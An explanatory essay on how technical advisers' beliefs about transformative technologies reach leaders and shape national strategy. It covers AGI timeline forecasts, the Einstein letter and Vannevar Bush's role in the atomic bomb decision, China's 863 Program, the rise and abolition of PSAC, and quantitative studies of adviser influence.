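# How technical advisers' beliefs about transformative technology shape national strategy

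## Technical advisers and technology forecasts

A technical adviser is someone a leader consults because that person claims to know a technology, whether or not they hold an official post. Heads of government have consulted such people when deciding whether to build atomic and hydrogen bombs, how to answer long-range missiles, whether to attempt missile defence and, in recent years, what to do about artificial intelligence (AI). The adviser offers a belief about what the technology will do and when it will arrive, which the leader usually cannot form alone. Sometimes the state spends heavily or restricts its trade because of that belief, and sometimes the leader listens but does what he or she already planned to do. Telling these two cases apart is hard and requires some defined terms.

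### Committees and personal advisers

Governments get much scientific and technical advice from advisory bodies, which are standing committees or offices. In the United States, the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* of 1972 defines one kind, the advisory committee, as any committee, board, panel, task force or similar group that a statute, the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. Such a committee needs a charter before it can meet, and it must keep detailed minutes. Its meetings must be public unless the president or the agency head closes them in writing and gives reasons. Its members should represent a fair balance of views. Officials, not the committee, make the decisions. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about it, or why he will do nothing.

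These rules don't apply to a personal adviser, because one person is not a group. The current version of the law, which the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) reproduces, also leaves out any committee whose members are all full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. A White House aide can therefore brief the president every week with no charter, no public minutes and nobody present to argue the other side. The Act also exempts committees that the Central Intelligence Agency sets up. Its rules are therefore weakest for the most secret technologies, which are often the ones that matter most to national strategy.

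One person can both chair an advisory committee and advise the leader personally, as chairmen of the President's Science Advisory Committee did from 1951 until Richard Nixon ended the committee in 1973. The personal role lets an adviser put a view directly to the leader before the leader decides.

### Forecasts and recommendations

A forecast that a technology will work within five years is different from a recommendation to build it, though people often confuse the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists what a decision-maker has to add to a forecast: values, a set of feasible options, fiscal and political constraints, and a tolerance for risk. Two people who accept the same forecast can therefore reach different decisions without either making a mistake.

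The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The scenario aimed for predictive accuracy and was, in its own words, "not a recommendation or exhortation". In November 2026 several of the same people published both a forecast and a recommendation in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The article forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and called for a pause in, or at least a substantial slowing of, work on the most advanced systems.

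The group calls for a pause partly because of the date, but also because it believes that companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. A president who accepted the date and the risk of theft but thought the alignment problem was manageable might well decide to go faster and guard the laboratories better.

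In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes the "issue advocate", who tries to narrow a leader's choice, often to a single outcome, from the "honest broker of policy alternatives", who sets out the range of options. Pielke considers advocacy a normal part of democracy but objects when it is hidden. A review in *Issues in Science and Technology* recounts his charge that the UN's climate panel engages in "stealth issue advocacy" by slipping policy assumptions into what looks like neutral analysis. Technology forecasts can hide advocacy in the same way. A leader who is told that a technology is five years away cannot easily tell whether the estimate came from the engineering or from the adviser's wish to see the technology built.

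### Transformative technology, timelines and AGI

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the balance of military or economic power between states. The definition is based on expectations because a government can reorganise its strategy around a weapon that later turns out not to work, and until then the weapon affects policy as much as a working one would.

Experts can also forecast how transformative a technology will be. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) used the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological impact, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. On average, the AI experts on its panel gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 but no higher by 2040, and another 35% chance of reaching a higher level.

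A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive. Useful timelines give probabilities by date, because a single year leaves out too much. When *AI 2027* came out, its forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can do). Their median, the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, was somewhat later, which the title doesn't show.

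A summary of a forecast can leave out important conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a headline median of 2050 for AGI, but that year assumes AGI arrives before 2100 (strictly, that most of the panel will agree it has arrived). The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the same method gives 20% by 2039. Multiplying medians is crude, but a minister told "about 40% by 2050" gets a different message from one told "experts say 2050".

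Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the autumn of 2023. Of these, 1,714 were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another 774 were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

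The forecast date for machines doing every job is 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task, though the two sound almost the same. If anything, the order looks backwards, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job made of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Only the people who got the "tasks" question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those who got the "occupations" question first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. So part of the gap may come from the questionnaire rather than from any view about AI. Either way, the earlier date gives a leader a reason to start planning, while the later one lets almost any government leave the matter to its successors.

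The effect also appears within one person's forecast, where a questionnaire cannot be the cause. The Decoder reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave even odds of "minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, by 2028. Legg expected "full AGI", which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

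Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from when it spreads into ordinary use and when it later affects productivity or military power. This distinction resolves many apparent disagreements. For example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Such differences also affected policy advice in exercises that RAND ran in 2024, where participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

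### From belief to decision

A forecast passes through five steps. An expert forms a belief about a technology, then gains access to a leader, directly or through someone who already has it. The leader judges the forecast, often by judging the expert, since few leaders can check the science. The leader then makes a decision, weighing the forecast against budgets, allies, elections and personal convictions. Later, events confirm or refute the forecast.

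The process can fail at any step. A good forecast may never reach the leader, or the leader may hear it and choose a worse one. The last step is complicated because a decision can change the events that would have tested the forecast. If a president hears that AGI will arrive by 2030 and responds by making it easier to build enormous data centres, AGI by 2030 becomes more likely.

### Rival explanations

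An adviser's belief influenced a decision if the decision would have been different, in content or timing, had the adviser believed something else. When a government does what an adviser's forecast seemed to call for, influence is one possible explanation, but there are three others.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader already wanted the policy | Speeches, votes or budgets in its favour from before the adviser arrived | The leader resisted it on the record and switched after hearing the forecast |
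| Events forced it | A rival's test, a war or a crisis came just before; governments with quite different advisers did the same | Governments facing the same events chose differently |
| Interested parties pushed it | Firms, armed services or agencies lobbied for it, and its terms favour them more than the forecast would justify | The strongest lobbies opposed it and lost |

These can all be partly true at once. An adviser may supply the argument for a policy the leader already wanted, and so affect its timing or scale but not its direction.

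The best evidence comes from cases where a leader stays in office but the advisers change. If policy then shifts, the advisers are a more likely cause. However, leaders choose their advisers, so new appointments may result from a leader's change of mind. Recent American AI policy does not provide such a case. Ben Buchanan, who expected AGI soon, left the White House in January 2025, and David Sacks, who was sceptical of such forecasts, joined it, but the president changed at the same time.

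The reverse comparison looks at the same advisers before and after the evidence changes. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. If a government that listened to the group had then changed its strategy, the timing would suggest that the group had influenced it. But officials can read METR's report too, and might have made the change without any adviser.

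Records of meetings are probably the strongest evidence of an adviser's influence, because they can show what a leader believed before the adviser spoke and what objections came up. But while formal committees have to keep minutes, a private talk with the president may leave no record except the adviser's memoirs, and advisers have good reason to remember themselves as important.

### Capture

Capture of technical advice takes three forms. A leader may depend on a single adviser, even an honest one, and hear no competing views. An adviser may bend the advice to serve an interest, such as a company, a laboratory, a branch of the armed forces or the adviser's own career. Or an adviser may tell the leader what the leader wants to hear, which makes the leader more confident but no better informed.

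The Federal Advisory Committee Act addresses similar risks. It requires safeguards so that a committee's advice will not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest", which covers both flattery and outside interests. It also requires balanced membership, which reduces dependence on a single adviser. The Act applies only to committees, so leaders who rely on a personal adviser have to provide these protections themselves.

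Advisers with a financial stake in a technology can still forecast it well. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. The leaders of AI companies, who had the largest financial stake, were only a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18. Forecasts from people with a financial stake therefore deserve closer checking, but the stake alone is a poor reason to dismiss them.

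### Prescience

Prescience means being right for the reasons one gave, rather than by luck. It also differs from calibration, which is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Judging calibration requires many forecasts, to see whether, for example, about seven in ten 70% predictions come true. An adviser on a transformative technology often makes only one forecast that matters, so evaluators have to examine the reasoning instead, by checking whether the intermediate steps happened as the adviser predicted.

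*AI 2027* is a good test because its forecasters wrote down the steps they expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In November 2026, they and their colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was already speeding up AI research by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their latest model had given this less than a 4% chance.

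If superhuman AI does arrive in 2027, the forecasters will deserve credit for predicting that AI would accelerate its own development. They will deserve less credit for the date. Progress was at first too slow to meet it and then faster than they expected from their own model, so the date would be right partly because two errors happened to cancel.

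## How a technical belief reaches a leader

In 1939 a small group of physicists in the United States concluded that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one first. Their belief reached President Franklin Roosevelt by two routes. In October 1939 a friend of the president brought him a letter, and Roosevelt appointed a committee, which obtained $6,000. In October 1941 the official in charge of American war research brought him the findings of a British study, and within fifteen months Roosevelt had approved half a billion dollars. It is hard to say how much of the difference in funding came from the messenger, because by the second meeting the physics was better understood and the war was much closer.

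### A letter to Roosevelt

The physicists tried an ordinary government office first. In March 1939, weeks after the announcement of nuclear fission (the splitting of uranium atoms), George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to brief its representatives. According to physicist Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's official account of the bomb project, the Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed. Nothing else came of the meeting.

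Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who worked with Fermi, wanted to reach higher levels of government. At first he and two other Hungarian émigrés, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, aimed only to keep Germany from getting uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium, so they went to him. The plan grew to include a warning to the president after Szilard talked to Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt (Library of Congress, 2020).

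In the letter, which he signed in August, Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium could probably release large amounts of power. He thought "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, though perhaps too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He urged the government to support research because he believed Germany was already doing so.

Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, attributes the delay to the president's preoccupation with Europe, where war had broken out on 1 September. The University of Washington Information School gives another reason: Sachs had a reputation as a talker, and the president's staff kept him at a distance. At the meeting, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about money, but he saw Sachs again over breakfast the next morning. In the Nuclear Museum's version, Roosevelt summed up the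 aim as making sure "the Nazis don't blow us up" and told his aide, General Edwin Watson, "This requires action!"

Roosevelt replied to Einstein on 19 October 1939, announcing a board made up of Lyman Briggs, who headed the National Bureau of Standards, and representatives of the Army and Navy. The committee first met two days later and reported on 1 November. Its report listed a bomb among the possibilities and asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments. The Army and Navy transferred $6,000 in February 1940.

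Einstein tried again in March. Roosevelt replied to Sachs by proposing another meeting with Briggs and the armed services, the same people to whom he had already delegated the question. (The letter is among Szilard's papers at the UC San Diego Library.) By the time they met on 28 April, they had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. They still made no definite recommendation, because the Columbia physicists had not finished measuring how many neutrons graphite absorbs.

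That caution was more defensible than it looks now. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, describes the 1939 effort as an attempt to find out whether bombs were worth worrying about. By that modest standard the committee did its job, though slowly. By May 1940 the Columbia measurements had shown that graphite absorbed fewer neutrons than physicists had thought, which made a nuclear reactor look more feasible. But funding stayed small. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a budget of several million dollars.

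### Vannevar Bush and the British report

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, wanted a national organisation for war research. He first won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, and cleared the plan with the armed forces and the science agencies. When he and Hopkins met Roosevelt in June 1940, with France about to fall, the president approved the plan in under ten minutes.

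Bush became chairman of the new National Defense Research Committee, which took over Briggs's committee. He removed the military members of Briggs's committee and, for security, barred foreign-born scientists from joining it. This excluded Szilard, Teller and Wigner, whose warning had led to the committee's creation. A year later Bush became head of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and reported directly to the president.

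Bush had access to Roosevelt for more than a year without asking him to pursue a bomb. The evidence he had was discouraging. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee told him that a bomb would not be ready before 1945, and in July a second review predicted no immediate applications. An official with access to a leader can hold a belief back as well as pass it on, and the case for a bomb went no further until Bush found it convincing.

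British scientists convinced Bush that an atomic bomb was feasible. In 1940 the British government had set up the MAUD Committee to study the question, and its members built on calculations by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, received a draft of the committee's report in July 1941. The committee estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make an enormous explosion. It thought that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. Einstein had been able to tell Roosevelt only that a bomb was conceivable, but Bush now had estimates of its size and completion date from scientists whom he, Conant and Roosevelt all respected.

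Briggs had received British findings too. Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD Committee, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why the Americans were doing so little. By his own account, he discovered that Briggs had locked the papers in a safe without showing them to his colleagues. Oliphant then lobbied other American physicists, and several people urged Bush to push the programme. Briggs and Bush had much the same physics in front of them, but only Bush took it to the president, so this is probably the fairest test in this story of how much the messenger matters.

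Conant received the final British report on 3 October. Six days later Bush met Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace, without waiting for a third Academy review that he had ordered. He summarised the British case, discussed the cost and stressed the uncertainties. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production without further approval. Roosevelt also agreed to pay for the work from a special source and to confine discussion of policy to six people: himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff. Bush and Conant ran the research, so the other four would probably get most of their information about the physics from them.

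This first expansion came before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the attack cannot explain it. In November the third Academy review, whose members had not seen the British report, reached broadly similar conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. Smyth records that Conant announced an "all out" effort on 6 December 1941, the day before the attack. The war helps explain how large the programme then became. In June 1942 Bush sent Roosevelt a plan costing $85 million, and in December a report that itemised $500 million. Roosevelt approved both.

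Historians disagree about when Roosevelt decided to build the bomb. The physicist Cameron Reed notes that the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission chose the meeting of 9 October 1941. Wellerstein gives more weight to mid-1942, when Roosevelt approved full-scale production, because several countries had research programmes and only the United States went further. Although the 1942 approval matters more for the weapon, the October meeting matters more for Bush's access to Roosevelt, because afterwards he no longer had to fight for a hearing. Bush sent Roosevelt a progress report on 9 March 1942, and two days later Roosevelt replied with a memo telling him to push the work "with due regard to time".

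Roosevelt rarely explained his decisions, so his reasons are hard to recover. Some of his approvals were just initials on a cover letter, and Reed argues that one handwritten "OK", which earlier histories date to January 1942, may be from June. According to Wellerstein, Roosevelt's adviser Bush would persuade him to approve one of Bush's own ideas and then present it as Roosevelt's, since people who felt free to disagree with Bush could hardly disagree with the president. Historians who look only at the orders may therefore credit Roosevelt with initiatives that began with Bush.

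### Four scientists write to Deng Xiaoping

A letter can work much faster than Einstein's did. In March 1986 four Chinese scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping proposing that China invest in strategically important technologies. According to China Daily, they wrote while President Ronald Reagan was pushing his "Star Wars" missile defence programme, and after the space scientist Ren Xinmin had argued at a symposium in Hebei province that China would fall further behind without its own space station.

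Deng agreed quickly. China's Ministry of Science and Technology says he personally approved the National High-tech R&D Program, which the government ran through three successive five-year plans. It is usually called the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter.

Although the four men went around the normal channels, they were veterans of China's nuclear-weapon and satellite work, so Deng did not need anyone to vouch for them. Their request was also easier to grant than the one Roosevelt received. Roosevelt had to decide whether one unproven device was worth pursuing, whereas Deng could back a range of fields without settling any technical question, and science and technology had been among his stated priorities for years. The letter may therefore have affected the timing and shape of the programme more than its direction. The accounts of Deng's decision come from the ministry in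 charge of the programme and a state newspaper. Both have reason to present him as decisive, and neither records who argued against the idea.

### A committee moves into the White House

The first standing committee for science advice in the United States had very little access to the president, although a committee whose job is to give advice should not need an intermediary like Sachs or Hopkins. A file in the Ford Library traces the idea of a presidential science adviser to 1950, when some scientists and the Pentagon's research board opposed it. In 1951 President Harry Truman settled for a low-profile Science Advisory Committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, which handled production for the Korean War. That committee was the White House's only source of independent scientific advice when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957.

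Within seven weeks President Dwight Eisenhower had moved the group into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), under James Killian, the president of MIT. Its members knew little more in November than they had in September, but Eisenhower now faced a frightened public and urgently needed people who could tell him how far behind the country was.

*Advice and Dissent* (1974), a book about scientists in politics by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, says the committee's main function was to act as a check on the agencies, whose recommendations to the president were sometimes self-serving. The committee supervised panels with several hundred scientists in all, and the adviser had a small full-time staff. *In War and Peace* (2002), a memoir by Guyford Stever, a later presidential science adviser, credits the White House scientists of those years with a part in creating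 NASA, improving long-range missiles and spy satellites, and "killing some truly bad ideas".

The nuclear test ban debate shows why an independent check on technical advice mattered. The Atomic Energy Commission, which designed the weapons, opposed stopping tests, and before Sputnik Eisenhower had no comparable group of scientists in the White House who could question its technical claims. In 1958 Hans Bethe, a physicist on the new committee, led a study of whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests and concluded that a monitoring network could catch all but the small ones. Eisenhower suspended American testing that autumn while the two sides negotiated.

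In a talk published by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), the physicist Richard Garwin recalled that PSAC gave Eisenhower analysis and support on arms control but could not deliver the comprehensive ban he wanted most. The committee could show the president that a ban was technically reasonable, but it had no such influence over the Soviet government or the ban's opponents in Washington.

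### Dissent and abolition

The committee lasted until President Richard Nixon abolished it. Some reference works date its end to 1961, under President John F. Kennedy, probably through confusion with the adviser's full-time staff, which became the Office of Science and Technology in 1962.

Two quarrels led up to that. The first was over a supersonic airliner that the government was helping to pay for. According to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*, its early backers were the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force, who saw it as the inevitable next step in air travel and feared that the Soviets or the British and French would build one first. A member of PSAC publicly opposed the project, and Congress cut off its funding in 1971.

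The second quarrel was over Safeguard, a system of missiles for shooting down incoming warheads. Nixon requested money for it in early 1969 and let it be known that he relied on the Department of Defense for technical judgments, not on PSAC or his own science adviser. Former PSAC members and former science advisers then went to Congress as private citizens and attacked the plan. One senator said he could not find a single former presidential science adviser who favoured deploying Safeguard.

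Officials also used scientists' advice without their consent. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, cited the report of an outside panel, the O'Neill committee, as support for the system. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, said that Foster was crediting it with recommendations it had not made. *Advice and Dissent* opens its chapter on missile defence with this episode. Foster used the scientists' authority to advance the Pentagon's ideas, whereas Bush had used Roosevelt's to advance his own.

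The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) met for the last time in the autumn of 1972, when it was due to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. Guyton Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, arrived as the members were leaving, and the physicist Luis Alvarez told him, "We've been fired." On 26 January 1973 Nixon announced a reorganisation that also abolished the Office of Science and Technology and gave many of its functions to Stever's foundation. Congress had sixty days to object and didn't. In August 1974, less than three weeks after Gerald Ford became president, the head of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to Ford's counsel to ask for a replacement for what Nixon had abolished (Ford Library, 1974).

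Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 1976, but the advisory committee did not return until 1990, when President George H. W. Bush set up a President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. George W. Bush re-established it in 2001, and later presidents have renewed it and chosen their own members.

### What access depends on

Stever thinks PSAC ended not simply because Nixon punished it for dissent, but also because the president had come to need its scientists less, even though they still worked for him. Under Eisenhower, the science adviser and the committee were almost the only people in the White House working on national security. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, greatly enlarged the staff of the National Security Council, and defence questions moved there. The scientists took on food, the environment and energy, where definite answers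 were rarer and other offices had competing claims.

Stever then became science adviser while running the National Science Foundation, and at first he had to send his advice through George Shultz, the Treasury secretary. In July 1973 the White House gave him a direct line to Nixon and a role in secret defence questions, at least on paper. In January he had told Shultz and the budget director that the president still needed something like PSAC, and they had answered that it would not happen.

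Timing can matter more than rank. The fall of France helped Bush, Sputnik helped Killian, and "Star Wars" probably helped the four Chinese scientists. Each time, somebody already had a proposal or a committee ready. Sachs also came at a dramatic moment, six weeks into a European war, but he was raising a possibility that even Fermi doubted. These cases are a biased sample, since historians seldom hear about the letters that a leader's staff turned away. A shock also does not help a leader tell good advice from bad. Bush, who was well placed and right about the bomb, was just as well known when he later misjudged the long-range missile.

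Advisers with access to a leader usually have to keep their advice confidential to keep that access. The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?* reports a meeting in Boston where past and present advisers discussed this problem. Their advice had to remain confidential to be useful, but their authority came from the public's acceptance of their expertise. Silence also hurts the leader, because a scientist who never speaks in public cannot do what Drell did and correct an official who misreports the advice. Lewis Branscomb, a former PSAC member, wanted an updated version of Eisenhower's committee, but the panel could not agree on that or any other structure its members proposed.

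## How far advisers' views move decisions

Vannevar Bush changed what Roosevelt did about the atomic bomb, or at least when he did it, but well-remembered cases like his are a poor guide to how much advisers usually matter. Political scientists and economists have studied larger samples, measuring how presidents' decisions vary with their advisers' attitudes to the use of force and how officials react when shown research. These studies did not look at technology forecasts.

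The largest of these studies, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024), covers American presidents during the Cold War. It tested whether presidents made more aggressive decisions when their advisers were more hawkish, meaning more willing to use force.

### Measuring hawkishness

The team collected records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which a president discussed foreign policy with advisers and no foreign leader took part. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council and the rest were informal, sometimes with a single adviser. The records contain 104,504 contributions by 1,134 people.

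The team estimated how hawkish the people in the meetings were from their biographies. It could not survey them, and it could not infer their hawkishness from their recommendations, because those were part of what it wanted to explain. Cold War surveys of American foreign policy leaders had included fifteen questions about force, such as whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. They had also recorded each person's sex, decade of birth, education, party, and military and diplomatic experience. The team trained a statistical model to predict the answers from these biographical facts, then applied it to the people in the meetings. The team also adjusted for party, since Democrats were the more hawkish party early in the Cold War and Republicans were later.

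The method gives each person a score from 0 to 1. In the example used to illustrate it, a 1954 meeting, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, scores 0.721 and President Eisenhower 0.384. The scores are rough. Vice-President Richard Nixon scores only 0.416, well below the Treasury secretary, although other scholars place him among the more hawkish Cold War presidents. Random errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so they could explain a weak result but probably not a strong one.

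Research assistants then listed every decision that had the president's approval and could have had a visible effect on foreign policy. They included decisions to raise military spending or speed up weapons tests, but not requests for more study or the creation of committees, so they would have left out a step like Roosevelt's appointment of the uranium committee in 1939. They found 950 decisions about adversaries and classed 702 as conflictual, a category that runs from threats to the use of force, and 248 as cooperative. That is roughly one conflictual decision for every four meetings.

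### What the meetings showed

The table shows how many conflictual decisions per meeting the team's models predict as one factor moves from its lowest to its highest value and the others stay at their averages.

| Factor | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' hawkishness, weighted by how much each spoke | 0.136 | 0.420 |
| Average hawkishness of all speakers, president included | 0.093 | 0.608 |
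| President's hawkishness | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| American military and economic strength | 0.203 | 0.315 |

The most hawkish set of advisers is therefore associated with about three times as many conflictual decisions as the most dovish set. The sixfold rise in the second row includes the president, so it does not measure the influence of advisers alone.

Even the threefold figure comes from comparing extremes. The most lopsided meetings were probably small ones where one person did most of the talking. For a more ordinary difference of 0.1 on the scale, the same model implies about 35% more conflictual decisions, which is still a large effect for a characteristic that the team guessed from people's biographies.

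The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect. This is surprising, since the president makes the decision, but the estimate rests on only eight presidents. Its margin of error runs from about 20% fewer conflictual decisions under the most hawkish president to about 40% more. Jost and colleagues found a similar result when they used ratings of the presidents by experts on American foreign policy. The evidence is too uncertain to show that presidents don't matter, but it gives little support to the idea that advisers merely echo them.

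The records also show how advisers might influence decisions. In a sample of 425 meetings, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend conflict than people at the 20th. Hawks talked more about violence and threats, and doves more about diplomacy and the adversary's interests. In another sample, about a third of presidents' contributions were requests for information or opinions. Participants disagreed with one another in 64% of those meetings, which would be unlikely if presidents had already decided and wanted only an audience.

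### Choosing the advisers

Because presidents pick their own advisers, hawks and confrontation could appear together even if the hawks changed nothing.

Presidents might hire advisers who already share their views. The team's main response was to compare meetings within the same presidency, which holds the president constant, and the estimated effect of advisers hardly changed. Only about 4% to 18% of the variation in hawkishness lay between administrations, and the rest lay among people who served the same president. If presidents hired people like themselves, administrations should differ much more.

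This evidence is weaker than it looks. The score partly reflects military and diplomatic careers, and every administration employs both generals and diplomats, so scores would vary considerably within each administration whatever the president wanted. A leader may also deliberately hire someone with different views. Malis (2024) models a leader who chooses an appointee while anticipating how that person will shape the advice in a crisis. Such a leader might appoint a hawk to look tougher in negotiations. The leader and the hawk would then have different dispositions, but the hawk's advice would still be part of the leader's plan.

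A president could also invite hawks to the meetings where he already leans towards conflict, so the team coded the topic of every contribution and controlled for it. It then ran a test that ignored the meetings. Over 501 months, it compared the average hawkishness of the most senior security officials with the number of new military disputes involving the United States, and found more disputes in months with more hawkish officials. The invitation list cannot explain that pattern, because the test counted officials whether or not they were invited, and a president cannot change who holds those posts from one week to the next.

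Neither test can rule out that a president had already privately made up his mind. If he had, he may have asked the generals how to carry out a strike, and they would have done most of the talking because of his decision. The data are observational, without random assignment of advisers to presidents.

The sample also limits how far the findings apply. It covers only American presidents, and 417 of its 950 decisions come from Eisenhower, who ran an unusually formal system of meetings. Jost and colleagues expect their findings to apply less well to dictatorships where an adviser risks punishment for disagreeing, and to governments that exclude advisers from deliberations, such as China's in Deng Xiaoping's early years. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, a review by Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025), similarly treats officials' influence as depending on how far a government centralises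 its decisions and how leaders select officials.

### Whose advice leaders follow

The same four researchers also studied which advisers get their way, by coding individual recommendations in a random sample of the meetings. Robert Schub, one of the four, described the results in a 2023 talk, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*. Hawkish advisers got their way more often, and so did advisers who put more effort into preparing before a meeting, but these were different people. More experience or better social connections did not help. The team thinks hawks succeed because other people, especially conservative leaders, defer to them. Joshua Kertzer, another of the four, was still reporting an advantage for hawks in April 2026, according to the MIT SSP seminar announcement *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026).

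The finding about preparation fits Bush's groundwork before his 1940 meeting with Roosevelt. The advantage for hawks is more worrying for technical advice. If leaders defer to people who sound tough, a forecast that a rival is about to get a new weapon may carry more weight than an equally well-founded forecast that it is not. Nobody in this work has tested that. The article controls for the number of people from the Defense Department, the military, the intelligence agencies and the State Department, but it does not count scientists separately.

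The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders puts more weight on the leader. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), she compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same officials advised two different presidents. George H. W. Bush had long foreign policy experience, and his son George W. Bush had little. Saunders argues that an experienced leader can monitor advisers better because he knows which questions to ask and what information is missing. He can delegate without losing control of what his advisers find out, and he is more likely to hear a range of views. An inexperienced leader tends to prefer policies that appear certain. On her account, the younger Bush's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse, and their experience could not make up for it.

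Two wars are a small basis for a general rule, and they differed in more than who was president. Jost and colleagues tested part of the argument on the decisions they studied and found that hawkish advisers moved experienced presidents as much as inexperienced ones. But they measured whether policy became more conflictual, while Saunders is mainly concerned with how well leaders judge and reduce risk. An experienced president might follow hawkish advice just as often and still prepare better for what could go wrong.

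Saunders also points out that expertise transfers badly from one field to another. Even chess masters lose their advantage when the pieces are in random positions. A president who had spent decades on alliances and wars would still have been a novice on nuclear fission. If Saunders is right, most leaders who face a new technology are in the younger Bush's position, however long they have been in politics.

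### Showing officials the evidence

Experiments can avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly choose who receives the information. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities, whose mayors control local policy much as heads of government control national policy.

Their main experiment covered 1,818 mayors at a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and about 38% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending reminders. In the uninvited group, 32% were. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points, or roughly four points averaged across everyone invited.

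So information alone can change policy, even after more than a year. But this was an easy case, because reminder letters are cheap, not obviously controversial, and already familiar to a third of the municipalities. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. That would matter a great deal for technical advice, where the leader often gets little more than a recommendation.

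In a separate experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then spend lottery tickets to learn what a real study had found. On average they moved about a third of the way from their estimate to the study's, though about a quarter did not move at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but by much less than statistics would justify. By the researchers' measure, they gave one study only 1.8 times the weight of another, though it had nearly 11 times as many participants.

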